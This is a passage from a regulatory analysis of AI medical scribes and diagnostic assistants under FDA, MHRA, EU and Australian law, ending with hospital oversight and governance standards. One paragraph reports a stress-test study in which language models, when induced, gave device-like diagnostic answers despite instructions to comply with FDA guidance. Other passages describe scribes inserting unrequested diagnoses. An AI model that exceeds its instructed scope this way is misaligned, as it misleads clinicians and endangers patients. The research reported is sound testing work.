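On a reasonable reading, a tool that retrieves named guidelines, shows how the patient's facts match them and flags missing information has a fairly good case for not being a medical device, while one that produces a list of diagnoses from the model alone, with no sources, has a weak case. A hospital can see which kind it is buying in a demonstration. The demonstration should use cases from outside the watching doctor's specialty, since Harvard's study of OpenEvidence found that clinicians often ask about fields other than their own.

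### Three tools worked through the rules

| Tool | Most likely status | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Not a device | Diagnoses or advice that the model adds to the note |
| Scribe with "insights" on | Non-device, a device under enforcement discretion, or a device the FDA oversees | Criterion 4, and any single or urgent recommendation |
| General-purpose chat tool asked for a diagnosis | Not a device, because of its intended use | Whether marketing or design shows a medical purpose |

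The vendor of a plain scribe can argue that the product has no diagnostic purpose and so does not meet the basic definition of a device. It can also cite the FDA's remark that documentation is administrative. If the scribe does count as decision support, the vendor can point out that the guidance lists patient summaries among the outputs that satisfy criterion 3. None of these arguments is conclusive for a scribe built on a language model, but together they make device status unlikely.

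The scribe may not stay within its purpose. According to the 2024 briefing, a product meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a health professional may hallucinate "a new diagnosis that was not raised during the interaction". The line about continuing chemotherapy in OLVG's draft shows that a real scribe can come close to this. One stray sentence probably does not change a product's intended use, but a template that makes the model complete the assessment when the doctor has not stated one is a deliberate design choice, and design is evidence of intended use. The hospital should ask what the scribe writes under the assessment heading when the doctor has said nothing about a diagnosis.

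**The scribe's "insights" function** suggests diagnoses, so the administrative and records exclusions do not cover it. It probably meets criterion 1 if it uses only the transcript and ordinary chart entries, but fails if it also interprets ECG waveforms or photographs of a rash. It meets criterion 3 if it lists possible diagnoses. If it gives only one, it does not meet criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if that diagnosis is the only clinically appropriate one. The outcome then depends on criteria 2 and 4, and therefore on the sources and explanations that the product shows.

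The department where a tool is meant to be used also matters. The FDA applies enforcement discretion to software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not to software that does so for acute back pain after an injury. If a vendor sells "insights" for use throughout a hospital, including the emergency department, at least some of the intended uses are time-critical. The hospital could sensibly switch the feature off there, but its legal status depends mainly on what the vendor intends it for.

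A general-purpose chat tool is probably not a medical device, even when a doctor pastes in a patient's history and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The FDA's 2024 briefing says that general-purpose models usually have no medical intended use, and a doctor's decision to use one for diagnosis does not mean its maker intended that use. The tool's answer would often fail the four criteria, because it may name a single condition and the product comes with no description of its intended patients or clinical testing. But the criteria only exempt software that would otherwise be a device.

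In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) used simulated clinical requests to test whether two popular language models could be induced to behave like medical devices. The FDA had authorised neither model for decision support, but the models readily gave device-like answers across a range of scenarios. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), reports that they did so even though the researchers had instructed them to comply with the FDA's guidance. Device-like answers were most common in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Criterion 4 is also hardest to meet in emergencies, because clinicians have the least time to check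 an answer.

The researchers were trying to provoke this behaviour, so the results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They tested only two models, both now at least two years old, and studied the kind of output rather than whether the advice was correct. The finding about instructions is still important for scribes. If a vendor says it has told its model not to diagnose, the hospital should test whether the instruction works in realistic conversations, including urgent ones.

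A change in the vendor's marketing could change how the law treats the same answer. Penn LDI notes that general-purpose models would likely qualify as devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. A diagnostic assistant sold to doctors therefore can't avoid device status by claiming a general purpose, and has to meet the four criteria for the decision-support exclusion. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. ChatGPT Health is for patients, so the exclusion, which covers decision support for professionals, would not protect it. Their argument does not show that an ordinary chatbot becomes a device when a doctor uses it.

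### The argument over the lighter approach

Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*, report that the FDA described the January guidance as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The critics have a point about single recommendations, because the statute protects software that supports or provides "recommendations" and does not say that each one needs an alternative. Requiring several options also encourages vendors to add poor ones, which would not make patients safer. A vendor whose product falls outside device law can also correct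 a fault without first working out whether the change needs FDA review.

The main weakness of the new policy is that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice the vendor makes that judgment first. Suppose "insights" gave a single diagnosis in 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 weekly visits, and a second diagnosis was also reasonable in 50 of those 1,000. Nobody would have to look for those 50, and the guidance sets no limit on how many such cases can occur before the function falls outside the policy.

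The policy is also somewhat circular. It removes FDA review on the assumption that the software correctly recognises when alternative diagnoses are improbable, but that review is one way to get good evidence that it does. If the software follows fixed rules, the developer can list every situation that produces a single answer and ask specialists to check the list. This is impossible for a language model, because the possible inputs are unlimited and the same input can produce different answers. The lighter approach is therefore much easier to defend for older decision support software than for generative AI.

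On January 7, 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Vendors lost one official reference on gathering clinical evidence in the same week that the agency relaxed its policy on decision support.

### Later FDA work on generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting on generative AI on November 20 and 21, 2024. It met again in November 2025 to discuss AI devices for mental health. Experts at that meeting wanted a clearer distinction between products sold directly to consumers and prescription devices with clinical oversight, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*.

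On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It suggests judging the risk of a generative function by how independently the function acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes proposed testing that resembles the way medicine assesses doctors. The device would undergo standard tests of knowledge and safety, then checks in realistic clinical conditions, then monitoring in use. In one kind of check, the device runs alongside normal care while its outputs stay hidden from clinicians. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

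None of this settles whether an AI scribe is a medical device. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's web page for its discussion paper, says that the paper is not guidance and does not propose any policy change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not explain which generative functions are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

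The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part view of risk but wanted the FDA to keep software that is not legally a device outside the framework. If the agency agrees, the new tests may not apply to most AI scribes.

The FDA has reviewed few generative AI products. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, MedTech Dive reports. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which has a narrow language-model function supervised by clinicians. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. A hospital that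 wants an FDA-cleared diagnostic assistant built on a language model will find very few options.

### Duties that apply only to devices

The FDA assigns each device to Class I, II or III, and the requirements increase with risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. The others usually take one of three routes:

- **510(k) notification** is for a low- to moderate-risk device when a similar one is already legally on the market. The maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one.
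- **De Novo classification** is for a low- to moderate-risk device with no such predecessor.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices and normally demands the most evidence.

Device makers also generally have to register with the FDA, list their products, follow labelling rules and run a quality system, which is a documented process for designing the product, handling complaints and correcting faults. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and tell the FDA about recalls made to reduce a risk to health. A significant change to a cleared device can require a new review. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

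If a function is not a device, none of these duties applies to it. If it is a device under enforcement discretion, the duties covered by the policy still legally apply, but the FDA does not intend to enforce them. A vendor may still test its product and track complaints, but the hospital has to find out whether it does and write those commitments into the contract.

The vendor of the invented hospital's plain scribe therefore probably did not have to show the FDA any evidence of accuracy before the sale. It can also replace the underlying language model without asking the agency. Device law does not require the vendor or the hospital to report faulty notes.

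## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device in Britain and the European Union

From April 2025, NHS England treated any AI scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device. But on July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices in the UK, said that a scribe that only summarises is not one. European Union law has no specific rule for scribes, so vendors there must apply general rules on software.

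### How Britain changed its answer

Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, software that only turned speech into text could stay outside medical device law, but a scribe that used generative AI to write a summary needed at least Class I status, the lowest risk class. The Royal College of Physicians says suppliers also needed Class I registration to join the NHS's registry of scribe suppliers.

The manufacturer of a Class I device declares that it complies with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and registers it with the MHRA. Nobody outside the company checks the evidence before the sale, so Class I status gives a buyer only the manufacturer's own claim of compliance. TORTUS, a scribe that took part in the MHRA's testing programme for AI devices, was a self-declared Class I device, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. ABHI, a trade body for medical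 technology companies, told the MHRA that enforcement for such products had been "especially low-visibility".

The manufacturer of a Class I device must keep technical documents that include a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation, must monitor the product after sale, and must report serious incidents to the MHRA. The vendor of a scribe that is no longer a device has none of these duties under device law. Patients therefore lost some protection in July 2026, though Class I had never required an independent check of accuracy.

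The government wanted faster adoption, and in its 2025 announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, it blamed regulatory uncertainty for holding back AI note-taking. The MHRA then settled much of that uncertainty in guidance it developed with NHS England. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, says that the guidance did not change the law and that the earlier position was always "cautionary" and "interim". NHS England had therefore backed two opposite readings of the same legal definition within fifteen months.

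### The MHRA's nine examples

British law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which comes from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. Software is a device if its purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies that definition to nine imaginary products.

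| Example | What the product does | Device? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | No | It adds nothing to what people said |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | No | It adds nothing to what people said |
| 3 | Sorts information into problem lists, medication lists and order sets | No | It derives no new information |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes | No | It matches codes only to terms someone used |
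| 5 | Drafts letters and discharge summaries, partly from the patient's record | No | It presents existing information |
| 6 | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" | Yes | The insights suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment |
| 7 | Does exactly what example 2 does | Yes | The vendor claims that it guides diagnosis |
| 8 | Saves its own notes and orders tests without review | Yes | It makes clinical decisions and acts on them |
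| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, then recommends diagnoses | Yes | It analyses the data to reach a diagnosis |

In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output. A hospital can use the table as a test by asking about its own product:

- Does the vendor say anywhere, including in sales presentations, that the product helps with diagnosis or treatment or improves outcomes?
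- Can the product suggest a diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned and that is not in the record?
- Does it save notes or place orders before a clinician has approved them?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the product is probably a device. A yes to the third is less conclusive, because example 8 combines unreviewed notes with automatic test orders, and no example covers a scribe that files its notes without review but does nothing else.

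Examples 2 and 7 describe the same software. In example 7 the vendor claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and that claim alone makes it a device. The software would presumably stop being a device if the vendor withdrew the claim everywhere it appears, even though its notes would be no more accurate.

The rule makes some sense, because a doctor who has been told that a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more heavily, and a vendor that claims a clinical benefit should have to show evidence for it. But the rule also gives the lightest duties to the vendors that market their products most cautiously, whatever the quality of those products. A hospital should save dated copies of the vendor's website and sales slides, since under British law they help determine whether the product is a medical device.

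The MHRA considers the product in Example 6 a device, even though its vendor states that it only summarises and gives no clinical suggestions. The vendor also offers an "insights" button, which it promotes in sales material, and adds an on-screen warning that it does not replace ordinary diagnosis. A general disclaimer does not exempt a product if the vendor makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. The agency also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk, after safer design and other protective measures.

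Under **Example 4**, the software may offer the matching code if the doctor says "type 2 diabetes". If the doctor mentions only high blood sugar and a prescription for metformin, software that offers the diabetes code has deduced a diagnosis and falls outside the example. A language model can easily make that deduction, so the hospital should test the product on staged consultations in which nobody names the condition.

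The MHRA accepts that a generative product may sometimes go beyond its purpose, for example by hallucinating, and says that this does not in itself give the product a new purpose. The draft in which OLVG's scribe advised a patient to continue chemotherapy would therefore probably not have made the scribe a medical device in Britain. But the agency expects manufacturers to design products that behave as described, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present the product. If a scribe regularly produced unrequested diagnoses, its vendor would find it hard to argue that they were accidental.

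### The invented hospital under British rules

If the invented hospital were in Manchester, its plain scribe would match example 2. The scribe could also draft referral letters (example 5) and suggest codes (example 4) without becoming a medical device, as long as clinicians review everything and the vendor makes no medical claims.

The "insights" feature matches example 6 almost exactly. In the United States, the FDA would assess that function separately, and the vendor could argue that it meets the four criteria for decision support. The vendor has much less room to argue in Britain. Offering several diagnoses instead of one doesn't help, because in example 6 suggesting diagnoses at all is enough to make the software a device. Showing the reasoning may help only a little. The MHRA says that software may fall outside device law if it only provides reference information and clinicians rely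 on their own knowledge, and example 9 describes a product that shows little or no reasoning. But the software in example 6 is a device whether or not it explains its insights.

Switching the feature off at the hospital would probably not change the product's regulatory status, which depends on the use the manufacturer intends and promotes. A vendor might sell "insights" as a separate product to keep the plain scribe outside device law. None of the nine examples covers that arrangement. The hospital should ask which product and version the vendor's paperwork describes.

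A device also needs a risk class. For software like this, the British choice is mostly between two:

- **Class I** is the default, and the manufacturer certifies itself.
- **Class IIa** covers software that allows "direct diagnosis", and an outside organisation must certify it: an approved body for the British UKCA mark or a notified body for the European CE mark.

Software allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it supplies decisive information for making one, or if the manufacturer claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. The MHRA's example of decisive information is a scribe that calculates the probability of a disease for doctors to rely on when choosing treatment. "Insights" probably belongs in Class IIa because it is sold as supporting diagnosis. A vendor could reply that a few suggestions for a doctor to consider are not decisive,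 and declare the tool Class I. The hospital should ask for the Class IIa certificate or, if there isn't one, the vendor's written reasons.

Similarly, a diagnostic assistant that only retrieves published guidance for a doctor to read is arguably reference information, while one that takes a patient's details and returns likely diagnoses resembles example 9. A general-purpose chat tool probably falls outside device law, as in the United States, because its maker has not given it a medical purpose.

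### The objections, and the replies to them

The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribes do much more than take dictation, because they select and prioritise the information that appears in a summary. The college calls them "inference machines". It argues that if doctors base a diagnosis on the summary, the scribe is in effect supporting decisions. It also complained that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, as examples 2 and 7 show.

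The college expects responsibility for inaccurate notes to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Anne Kinderlerer, its lead for digital health, warned that weak regulation now could lead to failures, a loss of public confidence and harsher rules later. The college wants scribes that connect to patient records and help doctors order the right tests, but it fears that the MHRA's approach will leave hospitals with tools that cannot work together.

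The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who consider it unsafe for patients and object that it leaves doctors to check a scribe's accuracy without training them to do so. Experts also raised "lossy compression", in which software shrinks an audio file by discarding sound it treats as unimportant. This would happen before transcription, so a quiet "not" lost then would be missing from both the transcript and the note, and a clinician comparing the two would find that they matched.

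The MHRA reasons that a document can be useful for treating a patient even if the software that produced it has no medical purpose. The agency compares scribes to software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen and to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The textbook comparison is weak because a faithful copy leaves nothing out, whereas a scribe's note can. The meeting summary is much closer to what a scribe does, but it raises the same concern about omissions, since a summary that dropped one expert's warning could also harm a patient.

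The MHRA probably has the better argument about current law, because the definition depends on what a product is for and contains no test of how much harm it could do if it failed. The college is more persuasive about what the law should cover. The selection problem it describes is a real hazard, and clinicians find omissions especially hard to catch, but this is a reason to change the definition or find another form of oversight.

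techUK supports the ruling on grounds of proportion. It argues that most scribes on the market are administrative tools, and that a scribe should not face the same requirements as software that reads diagnostic images. The image comparison overstates the earlier burden, since a plain scribe needed only Class I status and diagnostic imaging software would normally belong in a higher class. techUK also notes that clinicians must still check what the software writes and that NHS boards must satisfy themselves that local oversight is adequate.

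It adds that NHS trusts can still demand device status when they buy a scribe. This option may be of limited use, because a manufacturer can declare a product to be a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. The vendor of a plain scribe would presumably have to start making claims like the one in example 7. A trust could instead write the protections of Class I into the contract, including risk analysis, clinical evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents.

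Nobody yet has good national evidence on how much harm scribes cause in British hospitals. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, has opened an investigation into their use there. Its document *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* says that adoption of scribes is accelerating while the safety implications are "not fully understood".

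### What the National Commission recommended

On September 10, 2026, six weeks after the MHRA's ruling, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended revisiting the definition on which the ruling was based. The MHRA had set up the commission as an advisory body, and it began work in September 2025 under Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations in all.

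The recommendation that matters most for scribes concerns the legal definition of a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants updates that clarify when software counts as a device. The Commission also found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, so regulators and buyers have a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. It found that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. If the government tightened the rules for Class I and also brought summarising scribes back into device law, their vendors would face stricter rules than they did before July 2026. The Commission did not recommend this, and it also asked for a proportionate approach to low-risk devices, so a new definition could equally confirm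 that plain scribes are exempt.

Other recommendations would affect a scribe with "insights" straight away:

- **Staged authorisation.** The MHRA would let hospitals use a new product under close supervision first, and authorise it fully once it had performed well. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain.
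- **Continuous monitoring.** Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform, including any decline.
- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including adverse incidents.
- **Enforcement.** The MHRA would gain stronger powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

These four recommendations deal with medical devices, so they would make little difference to a plain scribe under the current definition. Two others depend less on device status. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and health care providers to state who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted by HTN. It also wants the NHS to tell patients, in a proportionate way, when AI is part of their care. The invented hospital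 could do both now.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This did not change any law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The government will publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027.

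Until then, the July guidance stands. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for a plain scribe should plan for the possibility that the product becomes a medical device before the contract ends. The contract should state who would pay for certification and what happens if the vendor withdraws the product instead.

### European Union device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. Its definition adds prediction and prognosis to the purposes in the British definition. Its preamble states that software for general purposes is not a device merely because a hospital uses it.

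In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older law on Philips hospital software that helped doctors prescribe. It held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, but not if it only stores and transmits data. The court also accepted that one program can contain both device and non-device modules, which would help a vendor that sold "insights" as a separate module.

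A plain scribe falls between the prescribing software and the filing system. Under the EU's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, programs that only store, archive, communicate or search for data are not medical devices. Writing a summary goes further, so the vendor has to argue that the summary's purpose is administrative. The vendor can use the MHRA's reasoning, but a regulator in Germany or the Netherlands does not have to accept it.

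Once software is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation sets its class:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa.
- It moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves up to Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa or IIb.
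- All other software is in Class I.

"Insights" would be in Class IIa or higher, and could be in Class III if its vendor promoted it for spotting strokes in an emergency department. Every device above Class I needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

Rule 11 could also affect a plain scribe, because doctors use notes to decide on treatment. If a European regulator found that a summarising scribe was a device, the vendor would struggle to keep it in Class I, and a product that had needed no device paperwork would need outside certification. Under Britain's older, less strict rules, a scribe could be a device and still stay in Class I, as TORTUS did.

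Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulation under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement, while the MHRA's guidance covers England, Scotland and Wales. A vendor that sells the same scribe to hospitals in Manchester and Belfast has to assess it under both sets of rules.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. In practice, this means Class IIa and above. The scribe with "insights" would therefore be high-risk, unlike a plain scribe that is not a device.

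AI can also be high-risk because its use appears on a separate list in the Act. The list includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services, but not drafting clinical notes. If a hospital used its scribe's software to rank patients in the emergency department, that use would be on the list.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and postponed the main duties.

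| Duty | Relevance to hospital tools | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Scribe with "insights", if Class IIa or above | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | Emergency triage, but not note-drafting | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | Possibly scribes | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for products already on sale by then |
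| Rules for makers of general-purpose models | The language model inside the product | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A scribe that turns a twenty-minute conversation into a structured note alters the input a good deal, so its vendor should not assume the exemption applies.

Under the high-risk rules, the vendor must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documents, and design the product so that it is suitably accurate and a person can oversee it. The hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties would add to device law, which deals less with the hospitals that use a product, but hospitals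 have until August 2028 to comply.

The duties may never apply in that form, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed softening Rule 11 and removing most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices. A hospital planning for 2028 should check the proposal's progress before spending money on compliance.

### Australia's approach

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), decides what counts as a medical device in much the same way as the MHRA. A scribe that only records what people said is not a medical device. A scribe that analyses the conversation and offers a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not state is a medical device, and the vendor generally needs to enter it in the national register of therapeutic goods before selling it.

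Australia exempts some decision support software from registration. To qualify, it must give recommendations only to health professionals, and must not replace their clinical judgment or process medical images or signals. The exemption resembles the American exclusion, but an exempt product is still a device. The vendor must notify the TGA, meet basic standards of safety and performance, and report adverse events. "Insights" might qualify, in which case the TGA would at least know that the feature existed and receive reports of any serious harm.

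The TGA also reported in 2025 that some scribes were proposing diagnoses and treatments, and that vendors might therefore be selling them unlawfully. British and European hospitals could find that the scribes they use do the same. The MHRA tells manufacturers to reassess a product's legal status with every change, and a hospital can require the vendor to send it the result each time.

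## Who oversees a tool that is not a medical device

An AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a medical device in the United States or Britain, so the FDA and the MHRA do not oversee it. The other oversight bodies mostly oversee hospitals or record systems, and a hospital does not need approval from any of them before it starts using a scribe.

| Rule or standard | What it requires | Binding? | What anyone inspects | On failure |
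|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Medicare conditions of participation | Accurate records, a responsible board, a quality programme | Yes, for hospitals in Medicare | The hospital, including a sample of charts | Correction plan; ultimately, loss of Medicare payment |
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in decision support | Yes, for hospitals with federal funding | Mostly cases that patients complain about | Corrective action; ultimately, loss of federal funds |
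| SAFER Guides | A yearly self-assessment of the record system | Doing it is; following the advice is not | Usually nothing; the hospital attests | A smaller Medicare payment increase |
| HTI-1 disclosure rule | Facts about how developers built predictive tools | Yes, for certified record software, until December 28, 2026 | The software | The developer can lose certification |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Seven elements of AI governance | No | Nothing | Nothing |
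| Joint Commission AI certification | Governance in five areas | No | The hospital, not the product | No certificate |
| **England** | | | | |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety documents from the vendor and the hospital | Yes, in the NHS | Nothing routinely | No set penalty |
| Care Quality Commission rules | Accurate, complete records and good governance | Yes | The hospital | Warning notice or conditions on its registration |
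| Board letter of July 2026 | Five groups of assurances | No | Nothing | No stated penalty |

Most of the binding rules are general ones that do not mention generative AI, while most of the documents written for AI are voluntary.

### Medicare's rules on records and boards

Nearly every US hospital treats Medicare patients and so must meet the conditions of participation, the federal rules on how a hospital operates. These rules have no section on AI, but several apply to an AI scribe. Medical records must be accurate and complete, and the person responsible for the care must authenticate each entry. The hospital's governing body is responsible for services that contractors provide. A hospital that files 100 seriously faulty notes a week would struggle to argue that it keeps accurate records, even if another company made the software.

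State inspectors or a private accreditor recognised by Medicare check compliance. They are unlikely to find serious faults in notes. If one note in a hundred has a serious fault, an inspector who reads 30 notes has roughly a 74% chance of seeing no faulty ones. Even an inspector who reads a faulty note may not notice the fault.

The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is narrower, but it directly addresses decision support. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. "Insights" probably falls under the rule if it reads the patient's age and sex from the chart, but it is less clear whether a plain scribe does.

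### The SAFER Guides

The SAFER Guides are federal checklists for the safe use of electronic health records, and the 2025 edition has eight of them. For 2026, a hospital must attest that it has assessed itself against all eight or lose part of its annual Medicare payment increase. A hospital meets the requirement even if its assessment shows that it follows few of the recommended practices.

The guides mainly cover the record system, not the text a language model writes into it. They are useful to the invented hospital because the yearly review already exists and has staff assigned to it, so the hospital can add its scribe to the agenda.

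### The end of the federal disclosure rule

HTI-1 is a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software. Since January 2025, the rule has required certified software that includes a predictive tool to show users 31 facts about that tool. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and its known limits (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

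ONC has now repealed both duties. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14, but it still drops the AI disclosures. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review for Congress by GAO, the federal audit office.

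ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Some made the point, which seems right, that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and govern software, not bedside clinicians. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, makes the 31 facts a required item on the checklist for new clinical AI tools.

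The argument about the FDA is also weak for the tools discussed here, because much decision support is outside device law and the FDA does not review it. But a vendor that relies on the decision-support exclusion should already have much of the same information in order to meet the FDA's fourth criterion, and a hospital can ask for it.

The repeal changes less for ambient scribes than for other tools. HTI-1 covered predictive tools only when a developer supplied them as part of certified software. If the invented hospital bought "insights" from the company that makes its record system, HTI-1 probably required the company to provide the 31 facts, but it probably didn't require this of a separate scribe vendor selling the same feature. The rule probably didn't cover a scribe that drafts notes without making recommendations, whoever sold it.

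Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into the purchase contract and ask for them again with every model update. California hospitals will get some help from SB 503, which imposes a similar duty starting four days after the federal one ends.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission is a non-profit that accredits hospitals, and the largest body of its kind in the United States. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a membership organisation of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 they jointly published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which covers administrative and documentation software as well as clinical tools. A scribe is therefore within its scope whatever its status in device law. It has seven elements:

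- **Policies and governance.** A formal structure oversees AI, and the hospital's board hears regularly about uses, outcomes and possible harm.
- **Privacy and transparency.** The hospital tells patients when AI directly affects their care and, where relevant, asks for consent.
- **Data security.** Contracts limit what vendors may do with patient data and give the hospital a right to audit them.
- **Quality monitoring.** The hospital asks how the vendor tested the tool, then keeps checking it in use.
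- **Reporting of safety events.** The hospital voluntarily shares incidents, without naming itself, with an independent body.
- **Risk and bias assessment.** The hospital finds out whether the developer tested the tool on patients like its own.
- **Education and training.** Staff learn what each tool can do, where it fails and where to find the policy.

The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't specify how many notes a hospital should check or what error rate should make it stop using the tool, so two hospitals could both follow the guidance while one checks 500 notes a month and the other checks five.

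The guidance is too relaxed about monitoring scribes. It says that tools that help with documentation "can be checked periodically", while hospitals should check those that inform clinical decisions more often. But other doctors base their decisions on clinical notes. The guidance also tells hospitals to consider what could go wrong if a tool performs badly. A scribe can leave an allergy out of the record, so by that test hospitals should check it more than occasionally.

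CHAI followed with detailed playbooks in 2026, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* reports that hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification.

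The certificate covers the organisation and does not validate any product. A certified hospital could still have a poor AI scribe, although it should be better placed to notice. A vendor's statement that its customers hold the certificate is not evidence of its own error rate. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that organisations at any stage of AI governance can adopt the programme. That is good for small hospitals, but it may also make the certificate a weak indicator of how advanced a hospital's oversight is.

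### Whether an industry-backed coalition should set the standards

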